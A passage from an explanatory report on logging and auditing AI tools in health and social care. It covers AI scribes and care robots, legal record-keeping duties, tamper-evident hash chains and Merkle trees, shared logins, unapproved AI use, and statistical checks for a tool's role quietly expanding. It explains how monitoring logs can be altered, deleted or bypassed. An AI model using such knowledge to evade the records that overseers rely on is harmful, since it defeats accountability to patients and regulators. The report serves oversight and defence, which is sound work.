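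For each step, the log should show which other system the agent contacted, what it requested, what it received, whether it changed anything there and whose account it used. MedLog puts retrieved material under "internal artifacts", its only fully optional field. A council trying to keep an AI scribe out of old case notes should instead make the recording of retrieved material compulsory. The same field can hold the model's written reasoning, although this may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

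Noori and colleagues say that an organisation can adopt MedLog without its suppliers' cooperation by logging at a gateway that all calls to a model pass through. This works for a hospital that runs its own models. If a supplier hosts the scribe, the steps happen on the supplier's computers, and the council sees only the audio it sends and the note it gets back. Noori and colleagues also list logging agentic systems as future work, so the linked records are a reasonable design that nobody has yet shown to work on a care agent.

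### The ethical black box

Care robot researchers Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed in *The case for an ethical black box* that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, so that investigators could find out how and why it caused an accident.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a draft standard. The recorder can store joint positions, battery level, sound clips, camera images and the robot's decisions with the reasons for them. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so recording cannot affect the robot's behaviour. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

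The draft makes most of these fields optional, including the decisions and even the robot's version number. It also allows only one record describing the robot, with no obvious place for a history of updates. An investigator could learn what the robot did recently but might struggle to find out whether it behaved the same way a year earlier.

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle et al., 2020) shows how the recorder would help in a fictional case. Rose, an elderly woman, falls in her kitchen while reaching for a high cupboard, and her care robot fails to raise the alarm. The recorder holds data from the previous 24 hours. It has no entry for the fall, but it shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub that linked it to the home's sensors, and that it had asked aloud for help with the connection. Rose probably did not understand the request. The log explains why the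 robot didn't detect the fall, but the investigators learn only from interviews that a cleaner had been wiping the robot with disinfectant, which almost certainly damaged its own sensors.

The researchers then staged accidents with volunteers. *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) describes an April 2022 rehearsal of the kitchen fall with a real robot and two investigators who did not know the script. They examined the scene, the data and the sometimes unreliable witnesses, and correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident. RoboTIPS, the project behind these exercises, reports the same result from the full event that July. In a June 2023 exercise whose script included a software virus, the project's investigators used the recorder to help find the cause of a toy dog's strange behaviour.

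In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues staged two incidents involving a powered exoskeleton, a wearable frame that helps with lifting. Two warehouse workers scuffled, and later a box fell on the one wearing the exoskeleton. Every reading dropped to zero at the moment of the accident, which showed that the power had failed. The investigators could not settle whether the wearer had pushed his colleague in the scuffle. The recorder showed no arm movement by the exoskeleton, but a minor fault that day had stopped it from recording data from the muscle sensors. The investigators also found the data hard to interpret without an exoskeleton expert on the team.

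These exercises are encouraging, though the people who designed the recorder also wrote the accident scenarios. The investigators also knew that something had gone wrong and roughly when. Someone looking for role expansion won't know either of these things. According to Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, aircraft recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data and car recorders as little as 30 seconds. These periods are long enough to explain a crash but too short to show a social worker growing more reliant on a list of suggestions over months.

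### What the law requires

The most direct legal duty to log is in Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces. It requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a "substantial modification", and must support monitoring after it goes on sale.

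The Act's wording on modification comes close to requiring that role expansion be logged. Its definition of a substantial modification includes an unplanned change to the intended purpose for which the system was assessed. However, a tool could go far beyond its approved role and still be within the supplier's intended purpose, and this would not count as a modification under the Act.

The Act also leaves the contents of the log largely open, as appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out. The Act gives a detailed minimum list only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Some compliance material, such as BAUER GROUP's draft notes *Record-Keeping*, presents this list as if it covered every high-risk system. A care organisation that copied the list would log searches of a "reference database" that its scribe may not have, and could still omit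 the scribe's draft.

Article 19 requires suppliers to keep the logs for a period appropriate to the intended purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The duty covers logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Article 26(6) sets the same six-month minimum for care organisations, with the same qualification. The two duties should complement each other, but a contract still has to specify who controls which log.

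These duties do not apply yet. They had been due to start for many systems in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, these include systems used in access to essential services, so a tool that helps a public body decide who qualifies for care could fall into this group. The duties start on 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products, which include medical devices according to National Law Review. A scribe that only summarises may belong to neither group.

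Modulos, a company that sells compliance software, says that high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly, although those that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A hospital therefore needs a record of changes to an older tool even to know whether the tool has changed enough to need logs. The Act does not apply to an English council using a tool in England, but the council may benefit if suppliers build one logging system for all their customers.

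#### The unfinished standards

Technical standards should eventually fill in what the Act leaves open. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging for all kinds of AI systems. Its European counterpart, EN 18229-1, is meant to support the Act. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that the European text had gone out for public enquiry. iTeh Standards lists planned publication dates of 30 May 2027 for the European standard (*prEN 18229-1*) and 14 June 2027 for the European edition of the international one (*prEN ISO/IEC 24970*).

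Those dates leave suppliers about six months before the first deadline. A buyer can ask a supplier to follow the drafts now, but should be wary of any supplier that claims its product complies with a finished standard. EN 18229-1 is not specific to any sector, so a care organisation will still have to decide which fields it needs, such as the client's age group.

#### The US rule

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US federal health privacy law, already requires health organisations and the contractors who handle their data to have audit controls, which are mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems containing electronic health information (45 CFR 164.312(b)). Because the rule requires examination, an organisation that stores logs but never reads them does not comply. The rule does not list which events to record or specifically address an AI tool's inputs or outputs. HIPAA's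 six-year retention period covers policies and other required documentation, but it is not clear that it covers raw logs.

A revision of the HIPAA Security Rule has been pending since January 2025. McDermott Will & Schulte's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* lists the main proposed requirements, including a yearly compliance audit and yearly written proof that contractors have certain technical safeguards in place. This proof would help a hospital whose AI scribe runs on a supplier's computers. Hospitals have fought the proposal over its cost. Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* reports nearly 5,000 comments and a letter from more than 100 health systems and other organisations asking the government to withdraw the proposal.

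The existing HIPAA rule remains in force for now. The government has moved the target for a final new rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the work as a long-term action, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). Physicians Practice's *Plot twist* (2026) criticizes podcasts and webinars for already advertising the "new" rule.

### Why six months is too short

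Organisations tend to treat a legal minimum as the normal retention period, but six months is too short for several kinds of error in care. English councils are expected to review a care plan at least once a year. If an AI scribe leaves out the fact that a man can no longer manage the stairs, the reviewer may be the first to notice, and the log of the original visit could have been deleted six months earlier.

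Slow changes are even harder to detect. Suppose the share of drafts that social workers sign without editing rises by two percentage points a month, from 40% to 88% over two years. The last six months of logs would show a rise of about 12 points, which a manager might attribute to a better product or a change of staff. They would not show that most drafts used to need correcting.

Noori and colleagues describe a real case of drift at Clalit Health Services in Israel, where a model predicts which patients will need hospital treatment. In March 2023 Clalit's laboratories switched to a new kit for one blood test. The results began to shift, and Clalit's monitoring detected this within months. The researchers calculated that, without a correction, nearly 10% of patients would have had a risk score off by more than 0.1 percentage points after 18 months, and about 1% by more than a full point.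 These errors are small because the test had little effect on the model's scores. But someone who began investigating in September 2024 with six months of logs would have had no record from before the switch. The change log would not have helped either, because nobody had changed the model.

### What long retention costs

A complete log of the home visit would include a transcript of 53 minutes of conversation, in which a man may have talked about his continence, his savings and his quarrel with his daughter. Any details about his daughter would be kept without anyone having asked her. If the council logs 400 visits a month and keeps everything for two years, it will hold 9,600 such transcripts outside the case system, possibly on a supplier's computers. Noori and colleagues recommend protecting these logs as strictly as health records, limiting access and recording who reads them.

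Staff also have reason to worry about the log, which shows when the social worker opened her draft, what she changed and how long she took to sign. A manager could use it to rank the team by speed, which would penalise the people who read most carefully. The log itself would then be used beyond its approved role. Social workers who expected to be ranked this way might make a token edit to every draft, which would make the log worthless as evidence of review.

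Winfield, Winkle and colleagues note that investigators of major air accidents may use what they collect only to improve safety, not to punish individuals. A council could adopt a similar rule for routine monitoring and replace names in the logs with codes and job titles. The job titles would still show, for example, that students have started using the scribe. Someone would keep the key to the codes separately, for use when a client has come to harm. The rule can't be absolute, since a council could hardly ignore evidence that a worker had invented a visit. The council should tell staff this before logging starts.

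### Keeping less without losing the evidence

There are four main ways to handle the records, and they lose different things.

| Approach | What the council keeps | What it could still discover after two years | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full logging | Every transcript, draft and instruction | Almost any change that left an event | Holds the most intimate data about clients and staff |
| Sampling | Complete records of a few drafts, chosen at random | Changes that affect many drafts | Misses rare uses |
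| References | Times, users, versions and pointers to text in other systems | Who used which version, and on whom | The text may have changed or gone |
| Summaries | Monthly counts and averages | Slow trends in whatever somebody chose to count | Cannot answer a new question |

A small random sample will catch a change that affects every draft but can easily miss one that affects only a few. If 8 of the 400 drafts each month are kept at random, the first sample after the update will contain June's list of next steps, because the list appears in every draft. But if one social worker has told the scribe to list risks, and this affects 4 drafts a month, the chance that a month's sample includes any of them is about 8%, rising to about 62% over a year. Noori and colleagues warn that keeping extra records of unusual events favours cases that people already recognise as unusual, so it is unlikely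 to catch much role expansion, which mostly looks like ordinary work.

References suit numerical data. In Bern, each MedLog record pointed to cells in the hospital's database instead of copying them. References are riskier for an AI scribe, because a pointer to the case note leads to the version the social worker signed, and the draft she started from may no longer exist. Noori and colleagues observe that storing pointers can also keep MedLog outside the set of records that HIPAA defines as the patient's. This is convenient for a hospital, but American patients have a right to see the records in that set. The same researchers hope that patients will one day download a history of the AI used in their care, but if the logs fall outside the set, hospitals would have to choose to offer it.

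Summaries cost little to keep and reveal little about any individual unless the groups are very small. But someone has to guess in advance what will matter in two years. A council that recorded only the number of drafts and their average length might notice that drafts got longer in June, but would not know what the added text said.

A mixture works better than any one of these. Noori and colleagues suggest keeping full records during a pilot and after each major update, sampling at other times, and deleting detailed material sooner than summaries. The council could keep complete records from its scribe for the first three months and for a month after every update, and a random sample at other times. It would keep the complete records for 15 months, so that they outlast the yearly review, and the monthly summaries for as long as it uses the tool. Clients' visits outside those periods would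 still get a short entry listing the user, the case number and the version.

The council should keep the change log and every past edition of the role statement longest. They take up almost no space and contain nothing about clients, and without them nobody can interpret the other records. The council should also keep a few dozen drafts from March, with identifying details removed, as a baseline showing what a normal summary looked like. Removing names may not be enough in a small town, where many neighbours can recognise a man from his stroke, his farm and his three sons, so staged visits with actors would be a safer baseline than real ones.

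## Making sure the record is complete and unaltered

At St Mary's Hospital on the Isle of Wight, somebody deleted a D-dimer result from the record of a patient, Mr Dunne, so the emergency team never considered it. D-dimer is a blood test that helps doctors rule out clots. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Coroner raises concerns about management of patient records* reports the coroner's finding that a clinician could add or delete information under the login of a colleague who had left the terminal while still logged in. The clinicians treating the patient could not see these edits, which only an audit trail from the IT system could reveal.

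That worked because the audit trail still held evidence of the deletion. But a trail can fail in three ways: someone changes an entry, someone deletes an entry, or the system never logs the event. Cryptography can reveal changes and deletions if the care organisation sets it up properly, but finding unlogged events requires comparing the log with a separate count. When a supplier calls a log "tamper-proof", the buyer should ask which of these failures the claim covers. "Tamper-evident" is more accurate, since cryptography can reveal an alteration without necessarily preventing it.

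### How a hash chain reveals a change

Scientists used to prove the date of an idea by writing it in a bound notebook with numbered pages, leaving none blank. Anyone who later removed a page or squeezed in a paragraph would leave signs. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) pointed out that someone can change a digital file without leaving such signs, and proposed an electronic equivalent of the notebook.

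Their method uses a hash function, the same kind of formula that produces the fingerprint of a supplier's instructions. It turns text of any length into a code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find two different texts that have the same code.

A separate code for each entry would not be enough, because someone who edits an entry can compute a new code to go with it. Haber and Stornetta therefore linked each record to the one before. In its simplest form, the rule for a hash chain is:

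h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function and h(i) is the code stored with entry i. Each code is computed partly from the previous one, so it depends on every entry so far.

Suppose a log records how many seconds a social worker had each of five drafts open before she signed it. A real hash function is too laborious to work by hand, so this example uses a toy one. It multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the new entry and keeps the last three digits, starting from a code of 0. After a complaint about the third note, somebody changes its time from 9 seconds to a more acceptable 190.

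| Entry | Seconds first logged | Code stored | Seconds after the edit | Code recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 185 | 185 | 185 | 185 |
| 2 | 240 | 535 | 240 | 535 |
| 3 | 9 | 754 | 190 | 935 |
| 4 | 310 | 588 | 310 | 855 |
| 5 | 95 | 211 | 95 | 080 |

To recompute the third code, an auditor multiplies 535 by 7 to get 3,745 and adds 190 to get 3,935. The code should be 935, but the log holds 754. If the editor replaces 754 with 935, the fourth code will be wrong, because it was calculated from 754. The editor then has to replace that code and every code after it.

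Deleting the third entry breaks the chain in the same way, but deleting the last two does not, because the first three still form a valid chain.

The toy function would be useless in practice. Anyone could hide the edit by also lowering the fourth entry from 310 to 43, which brings its code back to 588. Cryptographers design real hash functions so that nobody can find a compensating change like this.

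### Why somebody else must hold the latest code

Whoever controls the whole log can edit it and then recompute all the codes. In the example, this produces a new chain that ends in 080 and passes every check. A supplier that hosts a scribe and keeps its AI event log could alter the log this way. Haber and Stornetta acknowledged a similar weakness in their scheme, where a cheat could still prepare a fake chain long enough to exhaust even the most suspicious challenger.

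The remedy is to send the latest code regularly to someone independent. If the supplier had sent the council the code 211 before the edit, a chain ending in 080 would reveal the edit. The saved code would also reveal whether the log's last entries had been removed. The company Surety has run a chain based on Haber and Stornetta's ideas since 1995. Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) shows Haber with one of its codes printed in the *New York Times*. A newspaper works well because nobody can recall every copy. For a council, an email to an outside auditor would probably be enough, and the auditor would learn nothing about the clients because the code is not readable text.

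The more often the supplier lodges a code, the less time it has to alter entries undetected. If it lodges one every Friday, it can rewrite Monday's entries on Thursday without anyone being able to tell. A daily code costs almost nothing more, but still leaves several hours in which someone could alter the log after something goes wrong overnight.

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* describes how to protect existing log entries from an intruder who breaks into the logging computer. The computer seals each entry with a secret key, computes the next key from it using a formula that cannot be reversed, and then destroys the old key. An intruder who takes over at noon finds the noon key but cannot work out the key from eleven o'clock, and so cannot forge the morning's entries. A second, trusted computer stores the first key and can check the whole log.

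Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that after the takeover, the intruder can make the computer log anything. Cryptography can't prevent deletion either. That takes something physical, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. Noori and colleagues describe a simpler precaution in MedLog, where the software sends its messages to a write-only address, so a faulty or compromised tool can add to the log but can't change earlier entries. An administrator of the log might still be able to change them.

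### Checking one entry among millions

Checking an entry in a hash chain is slow because an auditor has to work through every entry between it and the lodged code. The New York pilot of MedLog produced 2,914,264 records, so an auditor looking into one patient's complaint might have to process millions of them, nearly all about other people.

A Merkle tree avoids this. The logging software computes a code for each entry, then combines the codes in pairs and computes a code for each pair. It repeats this with the new codes until only one, the root, remains. The supplier deposits the root with someone independent.

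To prove that an entry is in the tree, the supplier gives the auditor the entry and the neighbouring code at each level. The auditor combines them one after another and checks that the result equals the lodged root. A tree of 8 entries requires 3 neighbouring codes, and each doubling adds one. A tree with 22 levels has room for 4,194,304 entries, so about 22 codes can prove that one record is among New York's 2,914,264. Codes are commonly 32 bytes long, so 22 of them take up about 700 bytes.

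*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a working log built on this principle. For a log of 80 million events, the prototype produced a 3-kilobyte proof, where a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. Crosby and Wallach assume that the organisation keeping the log may be dishonest from the start, which is the right assumption for a buyer checking a supplier. Their log can also prove that today's version still contains everything in yesterday's, so the supplier can't go back to an earlier point and replace what came after it. This only works if customers or their auditors compare the codes they receive. Otherwise the supplier could show one log to the hospital and another to the regulator.

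The design also lets an organisation delete records under agreed rules and prove that it deleted nothing else. This is useful for a council that wants to delete transcripts after 15 months.

Crosby and Wallach write that "tamper-evidence requires auditing". Somebody eventually has to compare the record with the lodged code, but not necessarily every day, since the code is just as useful in a dispute a year later. A council with a few thousand drafts a year doesn't need a tree, because a computer can check a chain of that length in seconds and a chain is easier to explain to a coroner.

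### False entries and borrowed names

A hash chain preserves false entries as well as true ones. Najib Naagi was a patient on a secure mental health ward in London, where a member of staff was supposed to look into his room every hour, on the half hour, to confirm that he was breathing. The notes recorded observations at 4.30, 5.30 and 6.30 in the morning. Healthcare Management's *NHS Trust admits inaccurate patient records after coroner's criticism* reports that CCTV showed only two observations, at 4.48 and 6.18. The support worker accepted that the records were wrong only when challenged while giving evidence at the inquest. The coroner's report, Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Najib Naagi*, attributes his death to natural causes.

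If the ward had used a hash chain, all three entries would have passed every check. The camera exposed them because it had recorded the same corridor independently of the person who wrote the notes.

#### Shared logins

A log entry records which account was used, but staff sometimes use each other's accounts. In *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, an interview study, most hospital interviewees denied sharing login details, but five members of the support team recognised that it happened. Most interviewees thought people would do it because they were short of time or had no computer to hand. In *A Qualitative Exploration of Workarounds*, interviewees in English mental health hospitals acknowledged that staff might work at a terminal while someone else was logged in, even though all users had their own smartcard. One called this "totally illegal". These interviews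 are good evidence that sharing happens, but provide little evidence of how often.

Sharing logins can hide role expansion. If a student uses a qualified social worker's account to run the scribe, the log shows an approved user doing an approved task. The scribe's recordings can help catch this, because nobody can attend two visits at once. If two recordings under one name overlap, somebody borrowed the account or left a recording running. Screens that lock after a minute or two would have made the edits on the Isle of Wight harder. But staff share logins partly because logging in is slow, so a shorter lock time works best with a quick way to log back in, such as tapping a badge.

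#### Wrong clocks

Suppose the home visit took place in July, when British clocks are an hour ahead of universal time. The supplier logs local time and the council's case system logs universal time. The social worker corrected the draft at 14:20 and signed the note at 14:33, but the case system records the signature as 13:33. Anyone who combines the two logs will conclude that she signed the note 47 minutes before she corrected it. The council can avoid this by requiring both systems to log universal time and take it from the same kind of time server. Somebody could also make a test recording once a month and check the logged times against a watch.

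A timestamp from an accurate clock can still be misleading about when an event happened. Staff in the English mental health hospitals often updated records hours, or even a few days, after the event. A chain fixes the order in which entries arrived, and Haber and Stornetta caution that if someone stamps a document after a delay, the stamp is evidence only that nobody has back-dated it. Each entry should therefore have separate fields for when the event happened and when someone recorded it.

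### Tools that no log covers

In 2023 a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT to help draft a report for the Children's Court. *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by the state's privacy regulator, OVIC, describes how the report counted a doll that the child's father had used for sexual purposes among the "age-appropriate toys" that showed the parents' care. A manager signed the report off. A department lawyer noticed its odd language about a week after the worker submitted it.

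The department then tried to find out how far the practice had spread. Its web logs showed that nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of the workforce, had opened the ChatGPT website between July and December 2023. The logs did not show what anyone had typed or what ChatGPT had answered. The department emailed all of these employees to ask how they used such tools, and ten replied.

Senior staff also reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year. They looked for signs of ChatGPT use, such as American spelling and unusually glowing descriptions of parents, and found them in 100 cases. But they often could not tell whether a strange passage came from the software or from poor practice, and reviewers sometimes disagreed. With an event log, they could have established the source in each document.

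The worker denied entering personal information. OVIC, the regulator, found on the balance of probabilities that the worker had done so, partly because colleagues described demonstrations that used clients' names. Neither OVIC nor the department could verify this objectively.

In June 2025 NHS England wrote to doctors saying that non-compliant voice tools were in wide use in clinical practice, according to Pharmacy Business' *NHS warns doctors against use of unapproved AI software*. In a US survey of more than 500 healthcare workers by the publisher and software company Wolters Kluwer, 17% said they had used unsanctioned tools at work and 40% said they had come across others using them, PharmiWeb's *Wolters Kluwer survey highlights threat of shadow AI in healthcare* (2026) reports. The true share of users could be higher, since this is awkward to admit in a survey about work.

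OVIC ordered the department to block a list of AI tools for child protection staff, keep the block in place until November 2026 and scan regularly for new ones. Blocking websites is sensible but doesn't stop social workers from using these tools on their own phones. The Victorian worker wanted to save time and make the writing look more professional, and an approved tool that did both would remove much of the temptation to use an unapproved one. It would also log the use.

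### Comparing independent counts

To find events missing from a log, the care organisation needs a count that does not come from that log. NHS England lists usage monitoring and comparing reported with observed figures among the ways an organisation can monitor its AI scribe. If the supplier charges by the run, its bill is a good place to start. The supplier has a financial reason to count every run, so the bill is likely to include runs that the organisation's log missed.

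Suppose a hospital logs each run of its AI scribe at its own gateway. The supplier bills it for 41,200 runs in a quarter, but the log holds 39,900, so 1,300 runs, or 3.2% of the bill, are unexplained. The hospital asks the supplier for an itemised list with the time, account and run number of each charge, then removes from the list every run that also appears in its log. Any pattern in the remaining runs helps to explain the discrepancy.

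| Possible explanation | How serious | What the leftover runs would look like |
|---|---|---|
| The logging server was down | Innocent, though the evidence is lost | All within one period, across every department |
| The supplier charges for automatic retries | Innocent | Each within seconds of a logged run by the same user |
| The two systems end the quarter at different hours | Innocent | All in the first or last hours of the quarter |
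| The supplier ran tests or demonstrations | Usually innocent | Test accounts and no real patients |
| A team reaches the scribe without passing through the gateway | Serious | One department, real patients, ordinary working hours |
| An update added a task that runs in the background | Serious | One extra run after each draft, from a particular date |
| Someone deleted entries | Serious | One patient or one member of staff, with a break in the hash chain |

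In this case, 610 of the runs fall on a day when the logging server failed, 420 are retries and 180 are the supplier's tests. The last 90 come from a discharge team that nobody had approved to use the scribe. Those 90 runs are about 0.2% of the bill. If the hospital had ignored any difference below 5%, it would have missed them.

Comparing only the totals would also be a mistake. If the log contained 200 runs that the supplier forgot to charge for, 1,500 billed runs would be missing from it, even though the totals would still differ by only 1,300. The two counts must also be independent. If a supplier produces both the bill and the log from one database, a match between them shows only that the database is internally consistent.

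If a contract charges a flat fee, there are no billed runs to count, but the organisation can compare the log with diary appointments or signed notes in the case system. This comparison can also hint at the use of unapproved apps, which appear in neither the bill nor the log. If a team made 300 visits and ran the approved scribe 20 times, its members may prefer to type their own notes, or they may be using another tool. Their manager should ask them, preferably in a way that gets more than a handful of replies.

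### Who should hold the log

| Holder | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Has the most detail, including versions and standing instructions, and the staff to run the system | Controls the evidence about its own product, and the log may disappear if the company fails |
| Care organisation | Can link the log to its own case records and doesn't have to ask for access | Its staff may want to alter the log after a death or a complaint, and it needs technical skill |
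| Third party | Has no stake in what the log reveals | Costs money, and becomes one more place that holds intimate conversations |

No single party should have sole custody of the record. Even if the supplier is distrusted, giving everything to the care organisation would be risky, because the false observations and the deleted blood test both came from inside hospitals. The supplier can keep the full log, while the care organisation receives a regular copy and the third party holds only the daily codes, which contain nothing about clients. The contract has to require this, because a supplier has little reason to volunteer it.

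A care home with 30 residents and a set of fall sensors can protect its records without building a Merkle tree. It can ask the supplier for a monthly file of every alert, with the time, room and software version. Free software computes a hash of the file in seconds, and the manager can email the hash to the home's accountant or to another home nearby. Schneier and Kelsey proposed a similar method for computers that don't trust each other, in which each computer records the other's latest hash. The home's hash protects the file only from the day it arrives, so a supplier that sends its own daily hashes offers better protection.

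The home can also check the supplier's file against its own record without any technical skill. Night staff note in a paper book each time they go to a resident because of an alert, and once a month somebody compares the book with the file. If the book has 14 visits and the file has 11 alerts, the manager can ask about the three visits with no matching alert. The book should also list falls that staff discovered themselves, because the supplier's file contains only alerts.

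## Reading the records for signs that the role has grown

Memorial Healthcare System runs six hospitals and a nursing home in South Florida, and staff at affiliated doctors' practices can look up its patients. From April 2011 to April 2012, someone logged in every day with the credentials of a former staff member of one of those practices, and reached the details of 80,000 people before anyone noticed. Memorial kept access logs but, according to NetSec.news, did not check them between January 2011 and June 2012.

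Memorial paid $5.5 million to settle potential violations of the privacy and security rules, according to the US Department of Health and Human Services' *$5.5 million HIPAA settlement shines light on the importance of audit controls* (2017). The case involved the names, birth dates and social security numbers of 115,143 people. Memorial had identified the lack of regular log review as a risk in several of its own analyses between 2007 and 2012. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, it first reported improper access by two of its own employees. An internal investigation then found 12 more users at affiliated practices, who had potentially affected another 105,646 people, more than nine-tenths of the total.

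A simple monthly check would have caught the daily logins. Someone compares the accounts used that month with a list of the people who still work at each practice. Even one account belonging to someone who has left is enough to act on.

BayCare Health System, also in the US, settled a similar case for $800,000 in 2025. A patient had complained in 2018 that a stranger had photographs of her printed records and a video of someone scrolling through her records on a screen (MLO, *$800,000 HIPAA settlement*, 2025). The login used to view them belonged to a former non-clinical employee of a doctors' practice. HHS again listed the failure to review activity records regularly among the potential violations.

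In November 2026 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), wrote to more than 200 health service leaders, asking them to confirm personally that their monitoring and audit systems work. The ICO's *UK health sector warned to tackle medical record snooping* (2026) explains that it wrote because health organisations had sent it over 300 reports of unauthorised access between January and mid-October. The National Data Guardian's *The difficult reality of inappropriate access to health and care records* (2026) suggests that logs go unread because even organisations with software that flags suspicious access often lack the staff time to check the flags. Many incidents emerge only when a patient raises a concern or a colleague notices something odd, so nobody knows how many there are.

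All these cases involve people snooping. A tool that outgrows its role will probably go unnoticed for longer, because no one is obviously harmed. A patient may well complain if a stranger has a video of her records, but she is unlikely to complain that a tool has started listing next steps. Someone has to look for such changes, and may have only a few hours a month to do it.

### Signals and their false alarms

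The table lists the ways a tool can outgrow its role, with a measure for each. The last column matters as much as the others because staff soon stop reading alerts that are usually false alarms.

| What has grown | Record that would show it | What to measure | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions: the scribe can now write to the case system | Change log, or a weekly list of permissions | Any permission that the role statement does not allow | An engineer's temporary access during a repair |
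| Users: a new department or job group | AI event log, matched to the staff directory | Runs by anyone outside the approved groups | A renamed department, or a recruit missing from the directory |
| People it is used on | AI event log, matched to ages and services in the case system | Runs on anyone outside the approved population | A mistyped date of birth |
| Hours of use | AI event log | Runs outside the approved hours | Staff finishing the day's notes at night |
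| Users' own instructions | AI event log (inputs) | Instructions containing "suggest", "recommend" or "risk" | A request to move the falls risk section to the top |
| Outputs: a new kind of content | AI event log (drafts) | New headings, and the share of notes with advice nobody voiced | The doctor gave the advice after stopping the recording |
| Reuse: another team works from the output | Access log | Share of AI-drafted notes opened by other teams, or from a different screen such as a funding panel's worklist | A complaint investigation |
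| Influence: decisions follow the score more closely | AI event log, matched to later decisions | Share of decisions that agree with the tool | A better tool, or simpler cases |
| Trust: staff correct fewer drafts | AI event log, if it captures edits | Override rate | Better drafts |

A single entry is enough to justify following up when it shows a permission, a user or a person that the approval didn't cover. If the council never approved the scribe for children, one recording of a child should be followed up, without waiting for a threshold such as 3% of recordings. Someone can run these checks monthly as a short list that should be empty. Most of the false alarms come from errors in the staff directory or the case system, and correcting those errors as they appear avoids having to explain the same false alarm every month.

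The reuse check needs some preparation, because the case system has to mark AI-drafted notes before anyone can count who opens them.

Signs that a tool's role has grown sometimes appear outside the logs first. Participants in the MHRA's February workshop suggested that suppliers watch customer reviews for signs of unintended use. A hospital could do the same with its staff message boards, where a tip such as "you can get it to write the risk assessment as well" may appear weeks before any chart shows a change.

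Influence is harder to measure, because staff may come to agree with a tool more often for good reasons. Tools with a cut-off allow a better test. Suppose a hospital's falls score flags patients who score 60 or more out of 100. Patients just above and just below the cut-off are nearly the same, so nurses using their own judgement should give bed alarms to similar shares of both groups. In March, 42% of patients scoring 60 to 64 get an alarm, against 36% of those scoring 55 to 59. By October the figures are 81% and 35%. Alarm use has nearly doubled just above the cut-off and barely changed just below it, which suggests that nurses have gone from considering the score to more or less following it.

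The hospital should first check whether anyone issued a policy of giving an alarm to everyone above 60. It also needs enough patients just above and just below 60. With 20 in each group, chance alone would give the gap between them a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points.

### Reading 300 notes out of 4,000

Someone has to read an AI scribe's notes, because no list of forbidden entries will catch advice that the scribe begins to add in the middle of an ordinary paragraph.

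Suppose a hospital's AI scribe writes 4,000 notes a month. Reviewers pick 300 at random, compare each with its transcript and count the notes that contain advice nobody gave, such as "advised to reduce alcohol" when alcohol never came up. At five minutes a note, the review takes 25 hours. When the hospital approved the scribe, 1% of notes had this fault.

Even if nothing changes, the count will vary from month to month because each sample is different. The average is

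300 × 0.01 = 3

and the standard deviation, which measures the typical variation around that average, is

√(300 × 0.01 × 0.99) = 1.72.

A control chart plots such a count month by month, with a line marking how high it might plausibly go by chance. The line is usually three standard deviations above the average, which here is 3 + 3 × 1.72 = 8.2, so the hospital investigates if reviewers find 9 or more. The table shows the chance that one month's sample triggers an alert at 9, and the chance if the hospital set the alert at 7 instead.

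| True rate | Such notes in a month | Average in the sample | Chance of an alert set at 9 | Chance of an alert set at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (normal) | 40 | 3 | 0.4% | 3% |
| 2% | 80 | 6 | 15% | 39% |
| 3% | 120 | 9 | 55% | 80% |
| 5% | 200 | 15 | 97% | 99% |

If the alert is set at 9, a tripling of the rate has a little over a 50% chance of triggering it in any one month, and about a 91% chance within three months. A doubling takes between six and seven months on average to trigger it. In return, the hospital gets a false alarm only about once in 23 years.

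The three-standard-deviation convention seems too cautious here. It suits a factory, where a false alarm may stop the production line, but in the hospital a false alarm means an afternoon of extra reading for somebody. An alert at 7 would give a false alarm about once every two and a half years and would catch a tripled rate in four months out of five, which looks like a better trade-off.

#### What an empty sample means

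The problem may persist even if reviewers find no such notes in a sample of 300. If the true rate is still 1%, the chance of finding none is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, finding none is therefore compatible with about 40 such notes a month. Dividing 3 by the number of notes read gives the approximate highest rate that remains plausible when reviewers find none.

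The count also treats all faulty notes alike. Forty notes that wrongly mention alcohol may do little harm, but one that tells a patient to stop taking a blood thinner could kill. The MHRA's participants similarly said that a mistake about an allergy in a summary carries more risk than most others. Reviewers should be able to raise an alarm about a single note, whatever the month's total.

#### When the change is in one clinic

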